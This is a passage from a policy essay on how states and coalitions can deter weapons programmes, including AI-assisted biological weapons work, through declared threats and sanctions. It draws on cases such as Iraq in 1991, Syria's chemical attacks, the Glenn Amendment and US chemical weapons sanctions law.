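Enforcement by a coalition adds another difficulty that a single state doesn't face, because every member benefits from the penalty but would rather let others pay for it. Suppose there are ten members. Each one that joins the sanctions brings 1 unit of benefit to every member, by making future violations less likely, and loses 4 units in trade. If all ten join, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. But a member that stays out while the other nine join gains 9 and loses nothing. Each does better by staying out whatever the others do, and if they all stay out, nobody punishes the violator.

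Real sanctions make the temptation worse because their cost falls mostly on the violator's neighbours and main trading partners, and each country that stops trading leaves more business for those that continue. A powerful violator can also retaliate against the individual members most likely to give in. China could do this to most of its trading partners. Any permanent member of the Security Council can also veto a resolution ordering other states to help.

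Members could agree that the sanctions take effect only if all ten join. A member that stayed out would then get 0 instead of 6, so each has a reason to join. But this gives every member a veto, so the violator needs to win over only one of them. If the rule required eight out of ten, no single member could block the sanctions, but two could stay out and still benefit. The members would then argue over which two, perhaps for months. They could settle this in advance by excusing the countries with the most to lose and having them pay into a fund for the rest.

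A looser kind of compensation has worked, at least briefly. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in April 1982, the members of the European Community agreed within about two weeks to ban imports from Argentina. The political scientist Lisa Martin has argued that Britain won their cooperation partly by linking it to other Community business, including a dispute over the budget. Italy and Ireland dropped out after a month, even though a fellow member's territory had been invaded and no one doubted who was responsible. A coalition acting on disputed evidence about a distant laboratory should therefore expect its members to drop out sooner.

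### Should the threat be clear or vague?

When a threat is clear, a violator knows what to expect, and coalition members find it harder to back out. A clever violator can also work out how far it can go without being punished. A vague threat keeps the violator uncertain and lets the enforcer choose its response, but the violator may guess that nothing will happen.

Leaders have usually preferred vague threats. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threats that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without naming them, and clear ultimatums nearly always came from leaders who had already resolved to fight. Vagueness also gave leaders excuses for not following through, since they could say that the opponent's act was not the kind they had meant, or that a small step already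 taken had fulfilled the threat.

The United States made it official policy to be vague about how it would respond to chemical and biological attacks. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to a chemical attack but declined to say what it would be. Two years later his successor, William Cohen, said that uncertainty about nuclear weapons added to American security. Officials called this policy "calculated ambiguity," a term that dates from around the time of the 1991 warning to Iraq.

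Sagan argues that the policy creates a danger he calls the commitment trap. A threat to use nuclear weapons may deter an attack because an adversary expects the president to carry out the threat to protect America's reputation. But if the adversary attacks anyway, the same concern for reputation may lead the president to order a nuclear strike that he would not otherwise have wanted. A government therefore cannot gain the extra deterrence without accepting the extra danger.

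Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose that without a nuclear threat, the chance of a biological attack in some crisis is 10%, and a president would answer an attack with nuclear weapons 5% of the time. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5%. Now suppose the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4%, but a president who has made it would carry it out 50% of the time. The chance of nuclear use is then 2%, four times as high. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how much worse the nuclear strike would be than the biological attack. Sagan complains that most supporters of the policy never made that comparison.

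His main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning was vague, but when the missiles turned up in October he felt bound by it. "Last month I said we weren't going to," he told his advisers, adding that he should have said the United States didn't care. He feared that doing nothing would increase the risks. He then made an even more dangerous threat, announcing that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full. That would have put him under pressure to retaliate even after an accidental launch.

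The recordings of Kennedy's meetings are good evidence that a leader can feel trapped by his own words, which is in tension with Snyder and Borghard's view that such words rarely matter. But in these meetings Kennedy and his advisers discussed Soviet reactions and the defence of Berlin, not voters. He also had strong reasons to oppose missiles so close to Florida, regardless of what he had said in September.

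Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, rejects the argument. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009), he asks how there can be a trap when nobody has promised a nuclear response, and he cannot believe that a president would order one for the sake of reputation. The Center replies that Tertrais relies on reputation elsewhere, when he warns that America's allies might build their own bombs if they came to doubt its promises. Sagan claims only that a feeling of commitment could tip the balance after a serious attack. He thinks a president would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons after a very small one.

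States also find it hard to keep a threat vague. In April 1996 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, told reporters that only a nuclear bomb could destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. After an outcry, the Pentagon had to deny that it was considering a nuclear attack on the plant. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, which went well beyond official policy. One government could not keep its officials to an agreed position, and a coalition would have dozens of ministers and generals who might depart from it. The short public statement that Gekker and colleagues recommend for threats to American AI would face the same problem if a coalition adopted it.

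Sagan would replace the nuclear threat with a firm promise of prompt and devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would be more willing to carry out. This reasoning favors sanctions even more, because they can be reversed. If a coalition feels trapped into imposing them after what turns out to be a laboratory accident, it can lift them, although that would not undo the lost trade or the harm to innocent people. The coalition could be clear about the trigger, the deadline for a decision and a minimum penalty whose burden every member has already agreed to bear, and leave any further response open. A violator could then be fairly sure of facing some penalty, and no leader would have promised a response they would dread ordering.

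## What happened when leaders drew red lines on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons?

American presidents have issued specific warnings to Iraq and Syria. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons in the war that its warning covered. Syria used chemical weapons, gave up most of them under threat, and then used them again. Since 2010, the Pentagon has also published several versions of a policy on nuclear retaliation for a biological attack.

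### Iraq, 1991

On 9 January 1991, about a week before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. In the letter, which appears in Bush's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), the president said he would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, or terrorism against members of the coalition. He warned that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for such acts.

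Aziz refused to carry the letter to Baghdad, and the Iraqi ambassador in Washington would not take it either, Bush told reporters in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991). The White House then published the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*.

Baker's spoken warning was more specific. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the coalition would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. "This is not a threat, it is a promise," he added. He didn't mention nuclear weapons, though he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that Iraq might face them. But Bush had already ruled out nuclear retaliation at a meeting in December, as Sagan recounts.

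Other officials made the message less clear. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, said the rules of the campaign would probably change if Iraq used such weapons. Vice President Dan Quayle said he could not imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then added that a president never rules anything out. Iraq could even have learned from a newspaper that there were no plans for a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack. The Los Angeles Times had quoted military officials as saying so in October 1990, according to *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion.

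Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but never used its chemical or biological weapons. It did do two of the three things Bush had said he would not tolerate. Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

On 22 February Bush accused Iraq of a "scorched earth policy" and gave it until noon the next day to start leaving Kuwait, the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Issues Ultimatum to Iraq* (1991) reported. Iraq denied burning Kuwait's oil wells. The fires helped convince Bush that Iraq was not negotiating in good faith, and the ground war began on 24 February. The coalition had spent months preparing the ground war, so it is hard to call it a penalty for the fires. Bush stopped the war after 100 hours and left Saddam in power. The Security Council later made Iraq pay compensation, including for the burned wells. In Resolution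 674, in October 1990, the Council had reminded Iraq that it was liable for damage caused by its invasion and occupation of Kuwait.

Senior Iraqis later said the nuclear threat had kept Iraq from using its chemical and biological weapons in the war. The head of military intelligence, Wafic al-Samarrai, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would certainly respond with nuclear weapons. Sagan gives two reasons to doubt such accounts. Iraq could win sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of a nuclear threat, and Saddam would rather tell his commanders that he had saved the nation from nuclear destruction than that he had feared for his own life.

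The captured records are better evidence, because Iraqi leaders did not expect outsiders to read them. In October 1990 a government committee studied what a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb would do to Baghdad. In November, about two months before Baker's warning in Geneva, Aziz told a meeting that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". In December the government rehearsed a large evacuation. Iraqi leaders seem to have feared American nuclear weapons before Baker hinted at using them.

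But Iraq's leaders also thought the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not Iraq used chemical ones. David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive that held the records, made this point in a talk summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010). Holding back offers less protection if a nuclear attack might come anyway. The threat to remove the regime had the same weakness, because Saddam believed Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Palkki also doubts that technical problems explain Iraq's restraint, since the head of the weapons programme told Saddam in January 1991 that everything was ready. He concludes that deterrence succeeded for several reasons rather than because of any single policy.

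One of those reasons may have been denial. Schneider (2009), in *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, points out that American troops had better protective equipment and training than the Iraqis, so Iraq had less to gain from a chemical attack. He adds that Iraq had made little progress in fitting its biological weapons to an effective delivery system, which makes its restraint with those weapons even weaker evidence that threats deterred it.

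Saddam also wanted to keep his weapons in reserve, to deter a nuclear strike or a march on Baghdad. After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used them in 1991 because its sovereignty was not threatened (MTV Lebanon, 2013). If so, the coalition's limited aim of freeing Kuwait may have restrained him as much as its threats did.

The same letter covered oil fires and chemical and biological weapons, but Baker attached a specific penalty, the end of the regime, only to the weapons. Iraq set the fires but did not use the weapons, which is consistent with the idea that a named penalty deters better than a "terrible price". Saddam's different plans for oil and chemicals could explain the result just as well. He valued the smoke as a way to hinder coalition aircraft and let his commanders decide when to start the fires, while he probably kept control of battlefield chemical weapons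 himself.

Within seven years, Baker, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had all revealed in memoirs that they never intended to use nuclear weapons. Schneider points out that Saddam was still in power, and that leaders in North Korea, Syria and Iran could read the memoirs too. Sagan worries that a future president, to avoid appearing to bluff again, will make a more explicit threat that is harder to back away from.

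### Nuclear threats against biological attack

In its 2010 nuclear posture review, which set out US nuclear policy, the Obama administration promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any country that had none, belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and met its obligations under the treaty. If such a country attacked with chemical or biological weapons, it would face a devastating conventional response rather than a nuclear one, and its leaders and commanders would be held personally accountable. This was close to the policy Sagan had recommended ten years earlier.

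Defense Secretary Robert Gates explained that officials had tried and failed to find a credible case in which a chemical attack would justify a nuclear response. According to the Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR*, they nearly ruled out a nuclear response to biological attacks as well. But they reserved the right to adjust their promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, citing the "catastrophic potential" of biological weapons and the rapid development of biotechnology. A scientific advance could therefore lead the United States to withdraw the promise.

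The first Trump administration widened that exception in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018). It repeated the promise but reserved the right to adjust it in response to any technology for "non-nuclear strategic attack", not just biological weapons. It said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include a major non-nuclear attack on civilians or infrastructure. A large biological attack would presumably count, although the definition does not mention one.

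President Biden's 2022 review returned to the Obama-era position that the fundamental purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Kakuk, writing for NTI, considers this an improvement. Biden's officials hoped eventually to make deterring nuclear attack the sole purpose, but they did not do so, and the review still allowed for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks.

The second Trump administration has chosen not to write a new nuclear posture review. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal review of nuclear strategy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the 2018 declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August, Colby and the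 commander of American nuclear forces confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

It isn't entirely clear which wording they meant, because the most recent formal review was Biden's but Colby had praised Trump's. Under either version, a state that killed large numbers of Americans with a biological weapon could not rule out a nuclear response.

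Colby wants more options for limited nuclear use. He argues that a president who can choose only enormous strikes will probably say "No". The threat of a smaller strike may therefore be more believable. But having smaller options would also make it easier for a president who felt bound by an earlier threat to carry it out, which is the danger in Sagan's commitment trap.

No state is known to have attacked the United States with biological weapons under any of these policies, but none was known to have done so in the decades before 2010 either. The record therefore cannot show which wording works best, or whether the wording matters. The 2010 promise also made little difference to the countries that worry American officials most. Russia and China have nuclear weapons, and North Korea has built them and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so none of the three ever qualified for it.

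Above all, these policies apply to attacks, so a government that used AI to design a biological weapon, or built and stored one, would not have crossed any line in them. If former Pentagon official Andrew Weber is right that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing such weapons, the possibility of nuclear retaliation has not stopped them.

### Syria, 2012–2018

President Barack Obama drew his red line on 20 August 2012, when a reporter asked him about Syria's chemical weapons. He said the line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculus. Aides later said he had improvised the phrase. He did not say how many weapons would have to be moved or used to cross the line, or what he would do in response.

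In June 2013 the White House concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin in several small attacks, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the Syrian rebels more military support. On 21 August, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States put the number of dead at 1,429, though other counts were much lower. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, and the United States, Britain and France blamed the government, which denied it.

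Obama decided to launch missile strikes, but support for them soon weakened. The British Parliament voted on 29 August against taking part. Two days later, Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval, which he looked increasingly unlikely to get. In a Pew Research Center poll, 48% of Americans opposed strikes and 29% supported them, so he had less reason to fear that the public would punish him for not carrying out his threat.

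On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry told a reporter that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea the same day, Syria agreed, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The Security Council made the disarmament plan binding in Resolution 2118. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

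The attacks had already resumed by then. From April 2014, government helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and international investigators later held the government responsible for three such attacks in 2014 and 2015. Syria could keep chlorine because it has many civilian uses, but the treaty bans using it as a weapon. Obama did not respond to the chlorine attacks with force.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The attack showed that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more. President Trump had made no specific threat beforehand, but three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. In June the White House did declare a consequence in advance, warning that Assad would "pay a heavy price" for another mass killing with chemical weapons. Two days later,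 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said the warning seemed to have worked.

The red line on chemical weapons in Syria did not deter their use for long. On 7 April 2018, chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta. A week later, American, British and French forces fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons.

Many critics, including Obama's former defence secretary Leon Panetta, have argued that the 2013 reversal damaged American credibility. The later record partly supports them. The Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019, most of them with chlorine, and found that about 90% took place after Ghouta. After Obama cancelled one strike, the Syrian government might reasonably have expected no response to smaller attacks.

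Obama's defenders reply that the threat achieved more than the strike would have. The Pentagon had estimated that seizing Syria's chemical weapons would take more than 75,000 troops, and bombing them could have released poison. Obama's planned missile strikes would have left most of the weapons in place. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals also kept them from the Islamic State, the jihadist group that overran much of eastern Syria in 2014. The disarmament was incomplete, however. After Assad fell in December 2024, international inspectors suspected that chemical weapons work had taken place at more than 100 sites, but his government had acknowledged only 27.

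Both sides have a point, because they are judging threats with different aims. The 2012 warning was meant to deter the use of chemical weapons, and it failed. The September 2013 threat was meant to make Assad surrender weapons he already had, and it largely succeeded. The second threat was also much more concrete because, unlike the first, it came with American warships in position and a specific act that would prevent the attack.

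The attack on Douma shows that a threat can be credible and still fail to deter. By 2018 Assad had good reason to expect a response, since Trump had struck the year before and warned him since. But the 2017 strike had damaged only one air base, and aircraft were flying from it again within days. In Douma, the rebels agreed to leave the day after the chemical attack. In the deterrence formula, the chance of a response (q) was high, but the harm it would do to Assad (C) was small compared with what he stood to gain (B).

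Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the second round of strikes, in April 2018. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but he had also retaken most of the areas he had been attacking with chemicals, so he had less use for them. The United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack in May 2019 but did not strike.

### Why single cases prove little

When deterrence works, no attack happens, and as Schneider notes, nobody can rerun history without the threat to see whether one would have. Iraq's restraint in 1991 is therefore only weak evidence that the American threats worked. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the threats had a real effect. Suppose also that Iraq had a 90% chance of holding back if they did, and a 60% chance even if they did not, because of the coalition's protective equipment or Saddam's wish to keep a reserve. Seeing Iraq hold back should then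 raise the observer's confidence to 60%.

Even when a red line is precise, it can be hard to tell whether it worked. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He said Iran must not produce enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms. Iran kept its stockpile below 200 kilograms until it agreed to limits in November 2013, partly by converting some of the uranium into a form meant for reactor fuel. This restraint may not have been a response to the red line, because Iran had begun converting uranium before Netanyahu spoke.

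Counting many cases helps, but leaders usually draw red lines where they already expect trouble. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 20 are dangerous and each has a 50% chance of violating a rule, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. Leaders threaten only the dangerous 20, which cuts their chance of a violation to 30%. On average, six of the 20 threatened governments and four of the other 80 will then violate the rule. Threats will seem to make violations much more likely, even though they prevented four.

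The bias can also run the other way. A leader may threaten a government that never planned to cross the line, then take credit when it doesn't.

Researchers have struggled to agree on which cases to count. In 1984 the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and they judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31 (57%). Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the same cases in 1990 and accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence. In many of the others, they did not think that the supposed attacker had intended to attack or that the defender had tried to deter it. The 57% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a new threat would work.

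Dan Altman's research on territory avoids some of this difficulty by studying acts that did happen. He counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized land and left its opponent to decide whether to fight over it, and only 13 when a threat made the opponent hand land over. Altman argues that states often exploit gaps in red lines, taking something valuable without doing the specific thing that would bring a war.

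Assad found such a gap with chlorine. A government that wanted biological weapons would have more gaps, since it could design a germ on a computer, test a harmless relative of it and call the work vaccine research. A red line that mentioned only a finished weapon would cover none of this work.

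## Have automatic sanctions laws stopped weapons programmes?

The US Congress has sometimes doubted that presidents would punish countries for building or using forbidden weapons, so it has written penalties into law. Two of these laws come closest to a working list of consequences declared in advance. The Glenn Amendment requires American sanctions on any country, other than the five original nuclear powers, that tests a nuclear bomb. A 1991 law requires sanctions on any government that uses chemical or biological weapons.

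### A penalty for nuclear tests

Congress first adopted the amendment, named after Senator John Glenn, in 1977 and passed a revised version in 1994. According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), a legal guide for Congress, the president must impose sanctions "forthwith" when a non-nuclear-weapon state detonates a nuclear device. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and a device counts if it is designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would release. These definitions make it hard for a country that has tested a bomb to argue that it stayed within the rule.

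The penalties end most aid, arms sales and government credit, and restrict exports of sensitive technology. American banks may not lend to the offending government, and the United States must oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The president could delay the sanctions for 30 days of a congressional session but not waive them, and the law had no procedure for ending them.

India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. President Clinton imposed the sanctions that day. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, when Clinton imposed the same sanctions on it. No president had used the law before, and officials took until 18 June to work out how to apply it. The other members of the G8 group of large economies agreed to hold back international loans that did not serve basic human needs, which postponed $1.17 billion in lending to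 India.

The penalty followed almost at once, but the threat of it had not deterred either country. The threat may have helped earlier, in December 1995, when American satellites spotted preparations at India's test site. The US ambassador warned of the consequences, including sanctions, and India held off. Before the 1998 tests, Indian scientists hid their work better.

Pakistan had less to lose because several US restrictions on aid were already in place before its tests, according to a White House list of the sanctions. Washington had first cut off aid in April 1979 over a secret uranium enrichment plant. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and American officials needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan could receive aid between 1982 and 1990 only because presidents waived the law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). A separate 1985 law, the Pressler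 Amendment, made military aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The last certification came in October 1989, a few months after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan had spent the decade developing a bomb. A government can reasonably expect a waiver for as long as the country imposing the sanctions needs its help.

The United States began lifting the 1998 sanctions within two months. The law exempted food from several of the penalties but not from the ban on government credit, so American farmers were about to miss out on a Pakistani order for 365,000 tonnes of wheat. Congress passed an exemption on 14 July, the day before bidding closed. In October it let the president waive many of the other penalties for a year, and Clinton did so on 1 December, after India and Pakistan had made commitments about further testing. A year later Congress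 removed the time limit. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the 9/11 attacks, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions. By 2008 the United States had agreed to let American companies sell civil nuclear technology to India.

A US government study in 1999 found that the sanctions had a relatively small effect on India's economy and a larger one on Pakistan's, though it could not fully separate these effects from those of other economic troubles. North Korea was the next country to come under the amendment, after it tested a bomb in October 2006. President Bush took about two months to apply the amendment, and North Korea had almost no American aid or trade left to lose.

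Congress had good reason to allow waivers, because a penalty that nobody can lift gives the violator no reason to change course. *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (Medalia and Rennack, 1998) described the option of trading waivers for specific acts of restraint. This required new legislation because the original law did not allow such a bargain. The 1999 waiver law's provision that waivers lapse if the country tests again is worth copying, because it once more gives India and Pakistan something to lose. Neither has tested since 1998, although they may have learned what they needed from that year's tests.

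### A penalty for chemical and biological attacks

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 followed Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and on its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. President George H. W. Bush had blocked an earlier bill in 1990, objecting that its mandatory sanctions were too rigid. The version he signed gives the executive more discretion.

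The process starts when the executive branch receives persuasive information that a government may have used chemical or biological weapons, or made substantial preparations to use them. The president then has 60 days to determine whether it did use them. In practice a senior State Department official usually makes the finding, and no outside body has to agree.

A positive finding brings a first round of sanctions. The United States ends aid other than food and urgent humanitarian help, stops arms sales and military financing, refuses government credit, and blocks exports of goods sensitive for national security.

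The accused government then has three months to avoid a second round of penalties. To prevent this, the president must be able to certify that the government has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances about the future, and will accept inspections by impartial observers (unless there is another reliable way to check). Otherwise, he must choose at least three of six further penalties: opposing development loans, banning bank loans to the government, widening limits on exports, limiting imports, downgrading diplomatic relations, and ending the landing rights of airlines the government controls.

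The president may waive any sanction by certifying that the waiver is essential to national security. Otherwise the sanctions last at least a year. To have them lifted, the sanctioned government must meet the same conditions and also make restitution to the victims.

Preparing an attack can therefore start an inquiry, but these sanctions apply only if the government carries out an attack. A government that developed and stored a biological weapon without using it would escape them. Another part of the Act covers some of this gap by penalising foreign companies that knowingly help such programmes.

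The United States has made at least six findings of use, against four governments. All of them concerned chemical weapons.

| Alleged use | Finding | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Syria: sarin attacks in its civil war, by spring 2013 | August 2013 | A few months |
| North Korea: killing of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with VX in Malaysia, February 2017 | February 2018 | 12 months |
| Russia: poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, March 2018 | August 2018 | 5 months |
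| Russia: poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, August 2020 | March 2021 | 6 months |
| Russia: chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops | May 2024 | Repeated use, with no single date |
| Sudan: chemical weapons in its civil war, 2024 | April 2025 | 4 to 16 months |

India was under sanctions two days after its first test because it had announced the test itself, but states do not announce poisonings. Sanctions under the 1991 Act are automatic only after an official has made a finding, so officials can still delay them by delaying the finding.

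Delays continue after the finding. The State Department concluded on 24 April 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons and sent that finding to Congress on 22 May, according to *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025). The first round of sanctions appeared in the official gazette, the Federal Register (2025), on 27 June. Sudan, which denies the allegation, did not meet the conditions for avoiding a second round. That round was due in late July 2025, but the responsible official did not impose it until 23 June 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *Additional Sanctions on Sudan Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control* (Baker McKenzie, 2026). *US imposes fresh sanctions on Sudan over alleged chemical weapons use* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the second round took effect on 20 July and added export controls, financial and aviation restrictions,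 and American opposition to international loans.

The second round of sanctions on Russia after the Skripal poisoning was also late. It was due in November 2018, when the State Department conceded that Russia had not met the conditions, but it was not imposed until August 2019. After the Navalny finding, the second round was about eleven weeks late. The Act does not penalise an administration that misses one of these deadlines, so a second round depends on members of Congress pressing for it.

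The waivers also followed American needs. In 2018 the State Department exempted space cooperation from the first round of sanctions against Russia, when American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian rockets. An enforcer that needs something from a violator will usually find a reason to grant an exemption.

This record shows little sign of deterrence. American officials have blamed Russia for three uses of chemical weapons, and the penalties for the first did not prevent the other two. But those penalties were mild. Syria and North Korea were already on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism when officials made their findings, and that listing barred most of what the first round of sanctions takes away. In July 2026 the United States told the international chemical weapons watchdog that Sudan had "remained in non-compliance in 2025", according to the Arms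 Control Association.

### The countries that never started

A list of violators cannot show how many governments the laws deterred. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that the nuclear laws succeeded through deterrence. He used statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new collection of American sanctions cases, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. He found that countries that depended on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes once Congress had made the threat credible in the late 1970s. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated governments with little to lose. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the decades after, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

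This is a selection effect, because the threat determines which governments end up under sanctions. Suppose 20 governments would each gain 20 units from having a bomb. Sixteen depend on the United States and would lose 50 units under sanctions, while the other four have few ties to it and would lose only 5. One of the sixteen wrongly believes the United States won't impose sanctions.

| Governments | Do they start a programme? | What happens under sanctions |
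|---|---|---|
| 15 dependent, believe the threat | No | They never face sanctions |
| 1 dependent, doubts the threat | Yes | It gives up, because 50 is more than 20 |
| 4 with few ties | Yes | They carry on, because 5 is less than 20 |

The United States imposes sanctions on five of the 20 governments and changes the mind of one, a success rate of 20%. But the law stops 16 of the 20, or 80%, from getting a bomb, because the threat alone deters 15. If the government that changed its mind had believed the threat from the start, imposed sanctions would have failed every time, and the law would still have stopped 16. Imposed sanctions can therefore have a poor record even when the threat of them is very effective.

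Sanctions have rarely stopped weapons programmes that were already under way. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts three successes in 22 cases. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book, Matthew Fuhrmann explains that imposed sanctions can still work if the government did not expect them or if they hurt more than it expected. South Korea and Taiwan fit the first condition because both had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws in the 1970s. Iraq and, for a time, Iran fit the second because they expected American sanctions but met much broader international ones.

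The critics accept that sanctions mattered but question how much of the decline the laws caused. The NPT took effect in 1970, only a few years before the laws. Miller accounts for whether each country had joined the treaty, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed expectations even for countries that had not. Julia Macdonald adds that the main suppliers of nuclear technology began coordinating their export rules in the same years, so a would-be proliferator faced more obstacles as well as a larger penalty. In terms of the deterrence formula, some of the decline attributed to punishment may have come from denial.

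Jayita Sarkar objects that American policy was never as consistent as the argument requires. Besides protecting Pakistan from sanctions during the Afghan war, the United States waived its rules to keep supplying nuclear fuel to India and stayed publicly silent about a suspected South African test in 1979. Miller treats such cases as exceptions, but whether the threat of sanctions deters a state depends partly on whether that state expects to be an exception. Taiwan had less reason to expect this than Pakistan, whose help the United States wanted in the Afghan war.

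Besides trade, Miller's measure of dependence also includes military aid and American troops on a country's soil. Losing American protection would have been far worse for South Korea than losing a loan. A coalition that threatened only trade sanctions against a biological weapons programme would have less leverage even over friendly states, and the least over Russia, China and North Korea, which Weber suspects of having such programmes. Adding members would help, because a country that can do without the United States may not be able to do without Europe and Japan too. Reliance on foreign AI chips could become another form of dependence.

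### How often do threats work by themselves?

The largest collection of cases on this question is the dataset described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). It covers 1,412 cases in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions on another. The United States led nearly half of them. Sanctions took effect in 845 cases, and the other 567 (40%) never went beyond a threat.

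That 40% includes both threats that the target gave in to and threats that the sender dropped, so it is not a success rate. The success rate also depends on which outcomes a researcher counts as success. The dataset separates full concessions, partial concessions and negotiated settlements. Suppose that 100 threats produced 20 full concessions, 10 partial ones and 15 settlements. The success rate would be 20% if only full concessions counted, 30% if partial ones also counted, and 45% if all three did.

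Such choices have produced large disagreements. An older, widely used collection by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott listed 40 successes among 115 cases of sanctions. A critic who rechecked the 40 in 1997 accepted five. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found no real concession in eight, thought six were not proper sanctions cases, and considered three impossible to judge. Morgan and colleagues record outcomes separately, so readers can apply their own standard. Morgan and Bapat have also corrected coding errors in earlier versions of the data.

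The new dataset's limitations matter more here. Almost half of its cases are pure trade disputes, over matters such as tariffs and quotas, and it mostly leaves out threats like the Glenn Amendment. Morgan and colleagues note that under such laws the United States is permanently threatening every country in the world, so counting each one that complies as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work. Denmark, for example, has never tested a nuclear bomb, but not because of American law. They therefore usually start a case only when a country breaks the rule, which is sensible but leaves out any country the law did deter. As a result, the dataset can show how well specific threats work in a dispute, but not how well a standing declaration works. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states is better evidence on that.

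The findings on specific threats agree with his. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, cites work with this dataset showing that threats of severe costs are far more effective than threats of mild ones. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* finds that threats work much better as the economic cost to the target rises. These findings give some reason to doubt that the first round of sanctions under the 1991 Act would deter anyone with few American ties.

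### What a government gets for obeying

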